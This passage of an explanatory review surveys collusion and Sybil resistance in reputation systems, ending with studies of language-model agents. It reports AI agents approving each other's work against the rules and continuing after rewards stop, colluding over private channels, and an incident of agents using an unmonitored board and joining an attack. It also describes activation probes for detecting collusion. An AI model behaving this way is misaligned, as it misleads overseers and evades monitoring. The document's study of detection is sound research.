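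The guarantee is weaker when honest groups are dense too. A large fan club can raise g, which loosens the limit, and FRAUDAR may then return the fans instead of the colluders. Because the limit is on the number of false ratings, it restricts a coalition's gains on a site that adds up ratings. It restricts them much less in a normalised trust matrix, where two colluders need only two ratings to give each other all their trust.

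## What evidence from outside the ratings can make the scores harder to manipulate?

If a coalition and an honest group have the same ratings, a detector that uses only ratings has to give them the same verdict. Telling them apart requires information the coalition can't create by rating. Christiano (2016) notes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many systems have no protection beyond a secret algorithm, low stakes, or side information about which users are malicious.

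### Why ratings alone can't stop Sybil identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a reputation function can't resist Sybil identities if it treats all agents alike. The exact statement needs two definitions:

- A reputation function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who is who. If two agents swap places in the network, they also swap scores.
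- A reputation function is rank-sybilproof if no agent can use extra accounts to draw level with or overtake someone who ranked above it. The attacker may divide the trust it receives among its accounts, and those accounts may rate each other freely.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is rank-sybilproof, except useless ones that always give everyone in a community the same score. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if an attacker can add only one account.

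The idea of the proof is simple if the attacker can add unlimited accounts. Suppose agent 2 ranks below agent 1 in a community of 100. Agent 2 opens 100 new accounts, one for each member, and has them rate each other as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping them changes nothing, so a symmetric function must give agent 1 and its duplicate the same score. Agent 2 owns the duplicate, so it now has an account that scores as high as agent 1, without any new rating from an honest agent.

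PageRank, for example, would give each half exactly 50% of all reputation if the walker's jumps go to a random account.

### Measuring trust from a starting point

An operator who knows even one real member can tell the halves apart, because that member is in only one of them. Reputation functions that start from a chosen agent are asymmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths or flows of trust resist Sybil identities.

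PathRank ranks agents by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting agent, with stronger trust making a shorter link. An attacker can't get closer to the start by adding accounts behind its own. It also can't push a higher-ranked agent further away, because that agent's shortest chain doesn't pass through the attacker. PathRank is therefore rank-sybilproof, but it ignores most of the ratings. An agent with 1,000 recommendations ranks no higher than an agent with one if their shortest chains are equally long.

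The max-flow method uses more of the ratings. It treats each trust value as the capacity of a pipe and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the starting point. Extra accounts can't raise the attacker's own score, because any flow that reaches those accounts has to come through the same pipes, but they can lower another agent's score.

Suppose the starting agent trusts agent 1 with 0.3 and agent 2 with 0.5, and agent 2 trusts agent 1 with 0.4. Under max-flow, agent 1 scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and agent 2 scores 0.5. If agent 2 moves its outgoing trust to a second account that nobody else trusts, agent 1 drops to 0.3 and agent 2 overtakes it. This example supports Loiseau, who lists max-flow as not rank-sybilproof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that max-flow is rank-sybilproof.

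Stannat and colleagues also point out that protecting each score isn't enough. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 0.5 can open 100 accounts behind its own, each with a score of up to 0.5. If agents with good scores receive free service, all 100 accounts can claim it. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total that an attacker's accounts receive with what the attacker contributed.

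### Pre-trusted agents in EigenTrust

EigenTrust, the algorithm of Kamvar and colleagues, starts from several trusted agents instead of one. As in Marcianò's correction, the walker follows the ratings with probability ω and otherwise jumps to a pre-trusted agent, but here the operator trusts these agents for reasons other than the ratings. Each pre-trusted agent i receives a share p_i of the jumps, typically 1/3 if there are three. The algorithm also uses the p_i as the initial reputations, and as the trust values assigned by any agent with no positive totals to normalise.

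Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing a network's designers or first few members, who have little reason to destroy it. They recommend choosing very few, because none of them should belong to a coalition.

If no coalition member is pre-trusted, the coalition gets reputation only from ratings. With x as the share of outsiders' trust that it receives and y as the share of its own trust that it keeps, its share of all reputation is

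R = ω(x(1 − R) + yR), so R = ωx/(1 − ωy + ωx)

If x is 1%, this gives:

| Trust kept inside the coalition (y) | Share without pre-trust | Share at ω = 0.85 | Share at ω = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.22% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 0.24% |
| 99% | 50% | 5.1% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.4% | 0.25% |

The equation also limits how far a coalition can multiply the trust it gets from outside. In each step, ωx(1 − R) flows in, and R equals this inflow divided by 1 − ωy. Since y is at most 1, R is at most 1/(1 − ω) times the inflow, which is 6.7 times at ω = 0.85 and 1.25 times at ω = 0.2. Zhang, Goel and Govindan proved an amplification bound of this form for PageRank in 2004.

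The bound doesn't limit how much trust a coalition receives from outsiders. At ω = 0.85, a coalition that earns 10% of outsiders' trust and whose members give all their own trust to each other would hold 36% of all reputation.

The protection also depends heavily on who is pre-trusted. If the coalition holds a share p of the pre-trust, its reputation becomes

R = (ωx + (1 − ω)p)/(1 − ωy + ωx)

If one of three pre-trusted agents is a colluder, the coalition's share rises from 5.4% to 37%, with x at 1%, y at 100% and ω at 0.85.

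Choosing pre-trusted agents from the trust matrix, as Marcianò does, is therefore circular. If a detector misses a coalition of ten in a community of 100 and the operator pre-trusts everyone, the coalition's p is 10%. Even at ω = 0.2, its share of reputation is 10.2%, compared with 0.25% if the detector had caught all ten members and flagged nobody else.

### Attacks on EigenTrust

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated file-sharing networks, most with 60 ordinary honest agents and three pre-trusted ones. Agents chose whom to download from at random, with probability proportional to reputation, but sent 10% of their requests to agents with no reputation so that newcomers had a chance. Honest agents mistakenly shared a bad file 5% of the time.

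| Attack | What malicious agents do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A: individuals | share only bad files and give trust to others who do the same | about 10% of downloads are bad |
| B: chain | share only bad files and pass their trust around a closed chain | about 10% of downloads are bad |
| C: camouflage | form the same chain but share some good files | up to 28% of downloads are bad |
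| D: spies | some share only good files and give all their trust to partners, who share only bad files | about 5,000 bad downloads for 400 to 500 good uploads |

In attack B, with 40% of agents malicious, 87% of downloads would have been bad without a reputation system. With the system, 10% were still bad. Some of these were honest mistakes. Others probably came from the requests reserved for agents with no reputation, since that group includes malicious agents.

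Camouflage did the most damage when half the colluders' files were good. Kamvar and colleagues argue that this is not worthwhile for the attackers, because once more than 20% of their files are good, each further increase adds more good uploads than bad downloads. Colluders who share more bad files than good ones also lose all trust from honest agents in the long run, because their totals become negative.

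But this also lets colluders keep that trust forever if slightly more than half their files are good. Someone who downloads 60 good files and 40 bad ones from a colluder still gives it a total of +20, which helps explain why colluders with 40% bad files did so well against EigenTrust in Li and colleagues' simulation.

Kamvar and colleagues conclude that using spies is probably the attackers' best strategy, since 500 good uploads led to about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 under camouflage. However, the spy experiment had 40 malicious agents and the camouflage experiment only 20, so the number of attackers could explain the whole difference. Kamvar and colleagues also report that 40 malicious agents without spies caused almost as many bad downloads as the group with spies, with only about 100 good uploads.

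The EigenTrust paper discusses two more attacks without simulating them. In one, an attacker opens thousands of accounts and replaces each one after a single bad upload. These accounts take over the 10% of requests reserved for newcomers, so honest newcomers are rarely chosen. In the other, an agent sends a virus once in every 100 uploads and the right file otherwise. EigenTrust doesn't address this attack, because the agent's rating totals stay high.

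The calculation also needs protection because there is no central server. A hash function selects several other agents to compute each agent's reputation, and they settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues say that a coalition with more than 40% of the network could influence these votes, an effect their simulations leave out.

### Verified outcomes and random audits

An operator can also check what agents did. If a file matches the original, it is authentic no matter who vouches for it.

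Checking every rating usually takes too many resources, but random audits can still catch a coalition that relies on many false ratings. For example, the ten colluders who avoid the frequency threshold by rating each other 19 times a year each give 171 false ratings. If the operator audits a random 1% of all ratings, it has an 82% chance of checking at least one of a given member's false ratings. For a pair who rate only each other, 19 times each, the chance is 17% per member.

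Making many small false claims doesn't help the coalition against audits, since each claim carries the same risk. But auditing 1% of the 2.1 million Amazon ratings that Li and colleagues collected would take 21,000 checks, and would cover an average of only 1.7 false ratings for each of the ten colluders. Honest raters also make mistakes, so one false rating proves little.

I think the best use of a detector is to decide whom to audit. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents and 1% colluding, the detector flagged 95 colluders and 198 honest agents. Punishing all 293 would be unfair, but auditing them is much less work than auditing all 10,000. The operator would still need some random audits to have a chance of catching coalitions that avoid being flagged.

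Rare but serious harm is hard to catch with spot checks. If an agent sends a virus once in 100 uploads and the operator checks 1% of uploads, it takes an average of 10,000 uploads to find one. Many outcomes also have no clear right answer, such as whether a translation reads well.

A coalition can also make its ratings true by carrying out the transactions it rates. Two sellers who sell each other cheap goods and deliver them on time will pass any check of whether the sales took place. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReputationChain*, a design for scoring companies in a supply chain, that a firm can perform perfectly for one close partner without being tested by anyone else. Their design stores records on a blockchain, which prevents later changes but can't show that anyone observed the recorded events honestly.

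### Deposits and costly identities

If accounts cost money, the attacker in Cheng and Friedman's proof has to pay for every account in its copy of the network. At $10 an account, duplicating 100 agents costs $1,000. But in the stronger version of the theorem, the attacker needs only one extra account. A fee therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and honest newcomers have to pay the fee too.

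Kamvar and colleagues suggest making it take effort to join, by having new users solve a puzzle that computers can't, such as a CAPTCHA. Yu (2008) notes in *SybilGuard* that an attacker can repost these puzzles on its own website and have visitors solve them.

A refundable deposit costs honest agents less. If money earns 5% a year, a $100 deposit costs an honest agent only $5 a year, while a cheater can lose all $100. But an attacker also loses only $5 a year if nobody proves it cheated. Deposits therefore need verified outcomes to work.

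*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) proves another limit, for blockchain networks that can confiscate participants' deposits after an attack. An attacker may keep some of its identities out of an attack, or attack with several at once, and no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both.

Ruan and Zhang (2026) combine deposits with verification in *AGNT2*, a proposed blockchain on which AI agents buy services from each other. The chain stores each agent's identity and reputation and holds payments in escrow. Agents can dispute a computation through a public, deposit-backed procedure that narrows the disagreement to a single step.

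The procedure can determine whether the chain processed a transaction correctly, but not whether a service was good. Ruan and Zhang expect disputes between agents to be about service quality, such as "garbage output", yet they leave quality disputes and the analysis of incentives for future work. Anyone could check an agent's reputation against the public record, but that record would include false ratings. The design has not yet been used in practice, and only selected parts of a prototype have been tested.

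*Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests a deposit that grows as agents coordinate more closely and is refunded when outsiders use what they built. Without the refund, the deposit would also penalise honest teams, whose links look the same as a coalition's. The ten translators from the earlier example would get their deposits back once customers used their translations. However, ten colluders could also recover their deposits by using Sybil identities as customers.

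### Paying for honest reports

Payments can encourage honest ratings when nobody can check the outcome. But rewarding raters for agreeing with each other discourages bad reviews of popular sellers, because a customer who has a rare bad experience expects others to report good ones and earns more by reporting a good one too.

The peer-prediction method corrects for this by using each rater's report to predict what another rater will say, and paying the first rater according to how accurate the prediction was. In Loiseau's example, half of all products are high quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of those and 45% of the rest. If one buyer has a good experience, the chance that another buyer of the same product does too is 71%, compared with 54% if the first buyer has a bad experience.

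Loiseau's slides use a logarithmic formula, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the other rater's report. Adding a constant so that nobody has to pay money in gives these payments, in dollars:

| Report | Other rater reports good | Other rater reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.90 | 0 |
| bad | 0.62 | 0.48 |

A buyer who had a bad experience can expect to earn $0.55 for reporting it and $0.48 for claiming it was good. After a good experience, the buyer can expect $0.64 for reporting it and $0.58 for claiming it was bad. Honesty is therefore the best choice if the others are honest.

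But if everyone always reports "good", each rater gets $0.90, compared with an average of $0.61 for reporting truthfully. No rater gains by being the only one to report differently, so this is also an equilibrium. Loiseau calls such equilibria less likely. That may be true of strangers who can't coordinate, but a coalition can agree on the equilibrium that pays best.

The coalition doesn't have to include everyone. Suppose its members always report "good", the other raters are honest, and the system compares each report with one from a random other rater. Working through the payments gives three cases:

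- If fewer than about 8% of raters collude, the coalition earns less than it would by telling the truth.
- Between about 8% and 20%, it earns more as a group, but a member with a bad experience would earn more by reporting it.
- Above about 20%, members have no reason to break the agreement.

These limits don't include anything colluders gain from a better reputation. In the example, a buyer who has a bad experience earns only $0.07 more by reporting it truthfully than by lying. To outweigh a $10 gain from lying, the operator would have to scale up all the payments until the average report cost about $89, though a better formula might cost less.

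Jurca and Faltings design payments to resist collusion. One way is to compare each report with several others and pay less for "good" when all the others are also "good", so that unanimous praise is no longer the most profitable agreement for colluding raters. This still requires enough honest raters, because if every report used for comparison comes from the coalition, its members can agree on a believable mix of good and bad reports.

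### Reducing the effect of suspicious ratings

Damping gives less weight to suspicious ratings, as SocialTrust does, so the system doesn't have to decide who is colluding or accuse anyone, though honest partners lose a little reputation. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also takes this approach, using decay rules to reduce what attackers gain from Sybil identities.

ReputationChain damps repeated dealings between the same two companies. In the simulations, the c-th successful deal has a weight of

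1/(1 + 0.8(c − 1))

The second deal therefore counts 56% as much as the first, and the tenth counts 12% as much. Twenty deals together have a weight of about 4. The system also multiplies each weight by the company's diversity, which is its number of different partners divided by its number of deals. Failures always count in full, so colluders can't use the discount to reduce the effect of their bad results.

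Spreading deals over more partners weakens the first of these discounts. A colluder with 171 successful deals gets a total weight of about 7 if they are all with one partner, but about 36 if it has 19 deals with each of nine partners.

Iftekhar and colleagues tested the design on 100 simulated companies, ten of which colluded. Colluders succeeded in 98% of their deals with each other, compared with 88% for honest companies. Everyone started with a reputation of 0.5, and anyone above 0.65 counted as trusted. The averages over 30 runs were:

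| Method | Reputation gained by colluders | Colluders above the trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of outcomes | 0.369 | 100% |
| Fixed decay over time | 0.359 | 95% |
| Several sources of ratings | 0.381 | 100% |
| ReputationChain without the discount for repeated deals | 0.182 | 85% |
| Full ReputationChain | 0.144 | 73% |

ReputationChain cut the colluders' gain by about 60%. A version without the discount for repeated deals achieved most of that improvement. The full version still trusted nearly three quarters of the colluders, and Iftekhar and colleagues state that it doesn't classify colluders.

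ReputationChain's settings explain why so many colluders stayed above the threshold. After calculating the weight, ReputationChain softens it so that a successful deal always keeps at least 40% of its effect. A colluder whose deals all succeed therefore settles at a score of about 0.66, just above the threshold of 0.65. A slightly higher threshold would have excluded many more colluders, so the 73% is due more to these two settings than to the method.

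The simulations also tested one company that controlled ten identities. Its average reputation was 8% higher than that of honest companies under the simple average and 13% lower under the system. But the system needs advance information about how well each identity has been verified, and 98% of the false identities still counted as trusted.

ReputationChain moves inactive companies' scores back towards 0.5, more slowly for companies with more verified deals. With this method, 17% of honest newcomers were below the trust threshold, compared with 36% when scores moved back at a fixed rate.

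The diversity rule could lower honest companies' scores if the system runs for long without resetting its counts. In a community of 100, a company with 1,000 deals can have a diversity of at most 0.1, however honest it is. Its successes would eventually have little more than the minimum effect, while its failures would still count in full. With the simulation's success rates, honest companies would then average about 0.59, below the trust threshold, and colluders about 0.65.

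## What changes when the agents rating each other are language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, decides what to do and writes the replies. It can read a whole conversation and give its opinion in words, which provides a reputation system with more information than a +1 or −1. But the opinion is still only a report, and other agents can now try to persuade the rater to give a particular opinion.

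### Reputations that the agents write themselves

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which each agent keeps its own record of opinions. After two agents meet, each writes a short description of the other and gives it a score from −1 to 1. Each also describes and scores itself. The language model generates the descriptions and scores from a prompt, without a formula. When the agents meet again, each revises its opinion of the other based on what happened, then decides whether to keep the other as a partner.

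Agents also gossip. An agent that reacts strongly to a meeting can pick a listener and tell it what happened. The listener rates the gossip on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible", considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the agent the gossip was about.

RepuNet therefore has no community-wide reputation, and nobody solves Tr = r. Its gossip rule still assumes, as EigenTrust does, that agents who behave well also report honestly, so an agent that always cooperates but lies about third parties would count as a credible source of gossip.

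Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet on 20 agents, half of them described as selfish and half as altruistic, in three games where cheating pays in the short run. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with partners who could keep more than they had promised. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
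|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These games included selfish agents but no coalition that falsified opinions, so they don't show how RepuNet performs under collusion. Removing gossip reduced RepuNet's benefit by only two to four percentage points. Most of the benefit came from agents' own experience, which a coalition can't change by praising its members to others. In a larger community, where agents mostly meet strangers, gossip would probably matter more.

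A mutual-trust detector would also work poorly on these opinions, because high mutual trust was the normal result of good behaviour. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, and in all three games the cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off the others.

### Scores based on measured contribution

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, take the ratings out of the agents' hands. A team of agents answers a series of questions. A separate language model, the judge, gives each team answer a reward from −1 to 1, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5, which changes after each question:

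new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η sets how fast the scores change. With η = 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.5 that did half the work on a completely wrong answer drops to 0.475. When the system combines the agents' next answers, it gives more weight to answers from agents with higher scores.

If the agents work separately, the system can measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change in the team's reward when that agent's answer is added to the others'. If the agents talk to each other, the judge reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution.

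If the formula is applied literally to Shapley values, it raises the score of an agent that spoils a good answer. The agent's contribution and the team's reward are both negative, so their product is positive. Anyone who implements the method should check how it handles the signs.

In their main experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues instructed three of the five agents to introduce subtle errors. They report that credibility scores raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points over the same system without them, but their table shows changes ranging from a 7-point loss to a 51-point gain. On one set of school maths problems, a simple majority vote did better than the credibility scores. The vote could succeed even though most agents had been told to introduce errors, because those agents sometimes switched to the right answer.

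Since the agents don't rate each other, they can't exchange high ratings. A coalition would have to fool the judge, for instance by having its members credit each other in the conversation the judge reads. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their saboteurs only followed instructions and that more sophisticated ones might escape the scoring.

The judge is also the weak point even when no agents collude. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller model, their best team's accuracy on the school maths problems fell by 54%. They concede that if the judge has to be much better than the agents, it might be simpler to have the judge answer the questions.

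### Two agents who approve each other's work

In the experiments closest to mutual praise, two agents check each other. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game for this, and Cahyono used it in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) to study what keeps collusion going. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of game histories across ten models.

In Cahyono's version, two agents called Alice and Bob repeat the following steps:

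1. Each checks a piece of code against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
2. They discuss their work in two rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each learns whether it earned a reward and writes private notes, which stay in its memory.

Under the rules, an agent may accept work only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit into the messages, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. But an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and accepting is usually more likely to earn them. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

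Cahyono let pairs play until they had both accepted twice, saved their history at that point, and resumed the same history under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
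| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
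| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start collusion, since pairs that never received one never colluded, but collusion could continue without it. One Gemini agent wrote in its private reasoning, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted.

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving it in the same seat under the same name. With no reward, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, so the pair's collusion ended. But the old partner still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomer's work in the three models, in the order of the table.

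While the reward stayed in place, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek showed no difference because even two new agents always colluded within five episodes. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

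Deleting only the old chat from memory reduced collusion to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting only the private notes had little effect in any model.

The most reliable fix was to make it possible to follow the rule. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted into the messages, and planted faulty work for Alice to review. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This result is also evidence against the suspicion that the agents were just repeating their last answer.

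The persistence of collusion may be somewhat overstated, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that take longer to start might also stop more easily. All the main results come from one game in which agents keep a full transcript of the past, and an agent that remembers only summaries may behave differently.

Whether most of this was collusion is also debatable. If collusion requires an agreement to falsify ratings, only 9 of the 45 histories come close, because only those began with an explicit agreement. In the others, including all 15 from GPT-6-Luna, the agents relaxed the rule without making a deal. The ratings weren't necessarily false either, since an agent that accepts good work without checking it breaks the rule but still gives a correct verdict.

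### What a reputation system would have recorded

Suppose a reputation system had counted each acceptance as +1 and each rejection as −1. Once Alice and Bob regularly accept each other's work, their totals for each other become positive, and normalisation assigns all of each agent's trust to the other. Two agents who read the complete logs and found good work would produce the same record, because the scores don't record how a reviewer reached its decision.

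Whether a detector would flag Alice and Bob depends on how the other reviewers behave. If the others all follow the rule, they reject everything, so Alice and Bob trust each other highly and no one else trusts them. The three-threshold detector would catch them. However, no one would trust the reviewers who follow the rule, and without pre-trusted agents all the reputation would go to the two who break it.

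If most reviewers relax the rule, as the 94% figure suggests they might, they accept work from everyone. Alice and Bob then have plenty of trust from other reviewers, so the detector would not flag them. The detector could find this behaviour only while it was rare.

Li and colleagues' counting method would miss the pair in any community because it requires at least 20 ratings in each direction, and Cahyono's main experiments ran for at most 13 episodes.

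Replacing a partner makes the record misleading. With GPT-6-Luna, after the reward stops, the old colluder accepts 73% of the newcomer's work over five episodes, for a total of about +2.3. The newcomer rejects everything, for a total of −5, which is normalised to 0. Mutual trust disappears, so a detector would no longer flag collusion, even though the old colluder still breaks the rule in about three out of four verdicts. The only effect on the reputations is that the newcomer looks good.

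An auditor would have to check whether the reviewer had received the complete log. Checking whether the accepted work was correct would not help much, since most of it probably was.

### Measuring the loss to the joint task

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, avoid ratings altogether and measure what a coalition costs the group. They give agents a task with a known scoring formula, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and the formula adds up the results. If x* is the set of decisions that the group would make without collusion, x is what it does with a coalition, and F is the scoring formula, the coalition counts as collusive at level Δ when

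F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

For example, if the group would normally score 100 and scores 80 with the coalition, the loss is 20.

Nakamura and colleagues also measure who bears the loss. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If the other agents' average regret is 0.3 and the members' is 0.1, the advantage is 0.2.

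To see whether agents would collude without instructions, Nakamura and colleagues gave two ordinary agents a private channel and compared the results with a group that had only a public one. They also asked a language model to read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. They tested 19 models, both with ordinary prompts and with prompts telling the pair to maximise its own reward:

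| | Ordinary prompt | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel. The count of 11 models is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a small advantage by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. Chance would produce a count of 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the explicit instruction is much clearer.

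Across models, the advantage and the message scores correlated at −0.24 with ordinary prompts and −0.14 with the instruction. With only 19 models, neither correlation differs clearly from zero. Some pairs planned in their messages to collude but chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. An auditor who looked only at messages or only at actions would miss one of these groups.

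False claims about an agent can also spread without doing much damage. In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents repeated the lie that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the group's score changed less. A trust score built on what agents believed would have exaggerated the harm.

A loss of this kind is different evidence from a trust score because the coalition can reduce it only by making decisions that are better for the group. Members can improve a trust score by changing what they say about each other, without changing their decisions.

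But a loss alone doesn't show collusion, because two incompetent agents can cause as large a loss to the group as two colluding ones. Nakamura and colleagues say that they infer collusion from behaviour, not intent. They also assume that the auditor knows who is in the coalition, which a detector is supposed to find out.

Some coalitions cause no loss to the group. In the hospital task, a coalition that included the agent in charge of shared resources could usually gain an advantage while the group's score stayed about the same as without collusion. Cahyono's agents might also cause no loss until one of them accepted faulty work. The method also needs a formula for the best possible result, and few real jobs have one.

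The private channel is less artificial than it may seem, because agents have found their own. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test discovered an unmonitored message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, which no rating system would have had access to, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

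### Reading the models' internal activations

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Probes offer a way to detect collusion that doesn't show up in ratings or public messages, as long as the operator can read every model's activations.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They combined each agent's results into one score for the group. They also tested the probes in a new setting, a card game in which one player passes on the card count through harmless-looking table talk.

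They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each of the four models tested, the best method reached at least 0.99 on the card game. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught 11 of 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples from the committee discussions.

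However, the best method differed from task to task, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose. A high AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for flagging. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which colluding agents knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked most runs correctly, but the share of colluders they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

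Training a probe requires examples of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi developed a method, J-PACT, that doesn't need them. It translates each agent's activations into a list of words that the model is inclined to say, then looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with anyone else. If g_ij measures how strongly agents i and j share a word, the score for that word is

g_ij − the average of g between i or j and each of the other agents

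with negative results set to zero. This is the familiar comparison of mutual and outside trust, applied to what agents have in mind instead of how they rate each other.

The averages across four models were:

| Task | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT does little better than guessing when the agents have different roles, because it assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, and they rarely are when they specialise. Two reviewers on a team with one programmer share ideas about reviewing, just as the ten honest translators share most of their trust. With four agents, the method also can't tell which of two pairs is colluding, because if agents 1 and 2 stand apart from 3 and 4, then 3 and 4 stand apart from 1 and 2 just as much.

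Both methods may partly detect the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. In the committee discussions, only the colluding agents' prompts told them to collude. Molinari and Bettineschi found words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 colluding agents after they had read their instructions but before they had written any of their reply. The words also appeared in 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions.

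Rose and colleagues' probes worked less well on agents that colluded without instructions, which fits this explanation. Those agents also played different games, so the lack of instructions may not be the only reason. In one of the games, the coordination appeared in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a detector that reads activations would be most useful here.

The card game gives better evidence that activations can reflect what agents do. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the receiving player's internal patterns for "hot" and "negative", two possible states of the card count. The player then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The patterns were therefore part of how the player decoded the secret message.

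### Agent markets and copied agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, connects this research to AI policy. It considers the possibility that very general abilities first appear in a network of specialised agents that buy services from each other. To keep such networks safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets. They also call for reputation systems that can't be manipulated and, citing Cotronei and colleagues, for ways to detect collusion between agents.

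Besides checking mutual trust, the proposal suggests searching transactions for circular trades. This would help detect coalitions in which each member trusts the next in a circle, which the pair rule misses. The proposal also warns that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Such algorithms may never rate each other, so a trust matrix would not reveal them.

Tomašev and colleagues want the market to block agents quickly when they breach trust, by revoking their identity and freezing their deposits. Doing this on the basis of a flag alone would be risky, because many flagged agents are honest when collusion is rare. For deposits, the proposal requires an independent AI overseer to verify the misconduct first. This is safer, but it makes the market depend on a good judge, as Ebrahimi's system does.

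Language-model agents also make it harder to tell whose reputation a score describes, because an operator can run 100 copies of one agent. If all the copies rate a supplier highly, the trust matrix contains 100 opinions that may amount to one. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family often made the same choice without communicating. A detector that looks for agents who agree about others, such as the one by Niknafs and colleagues, could mistake these copies for a coalition.

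Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. A market could then count all of one owner's copies as a single rater. This doesn't help when an agent changes but its identity stays the same. Cahyono's newcomers kept their predecessors' names but behaved completely differently, so a score earned before the memory wipe would have been wrong afterwards. An agent copied with its memory to a new account would probably behave as before but lose its record.

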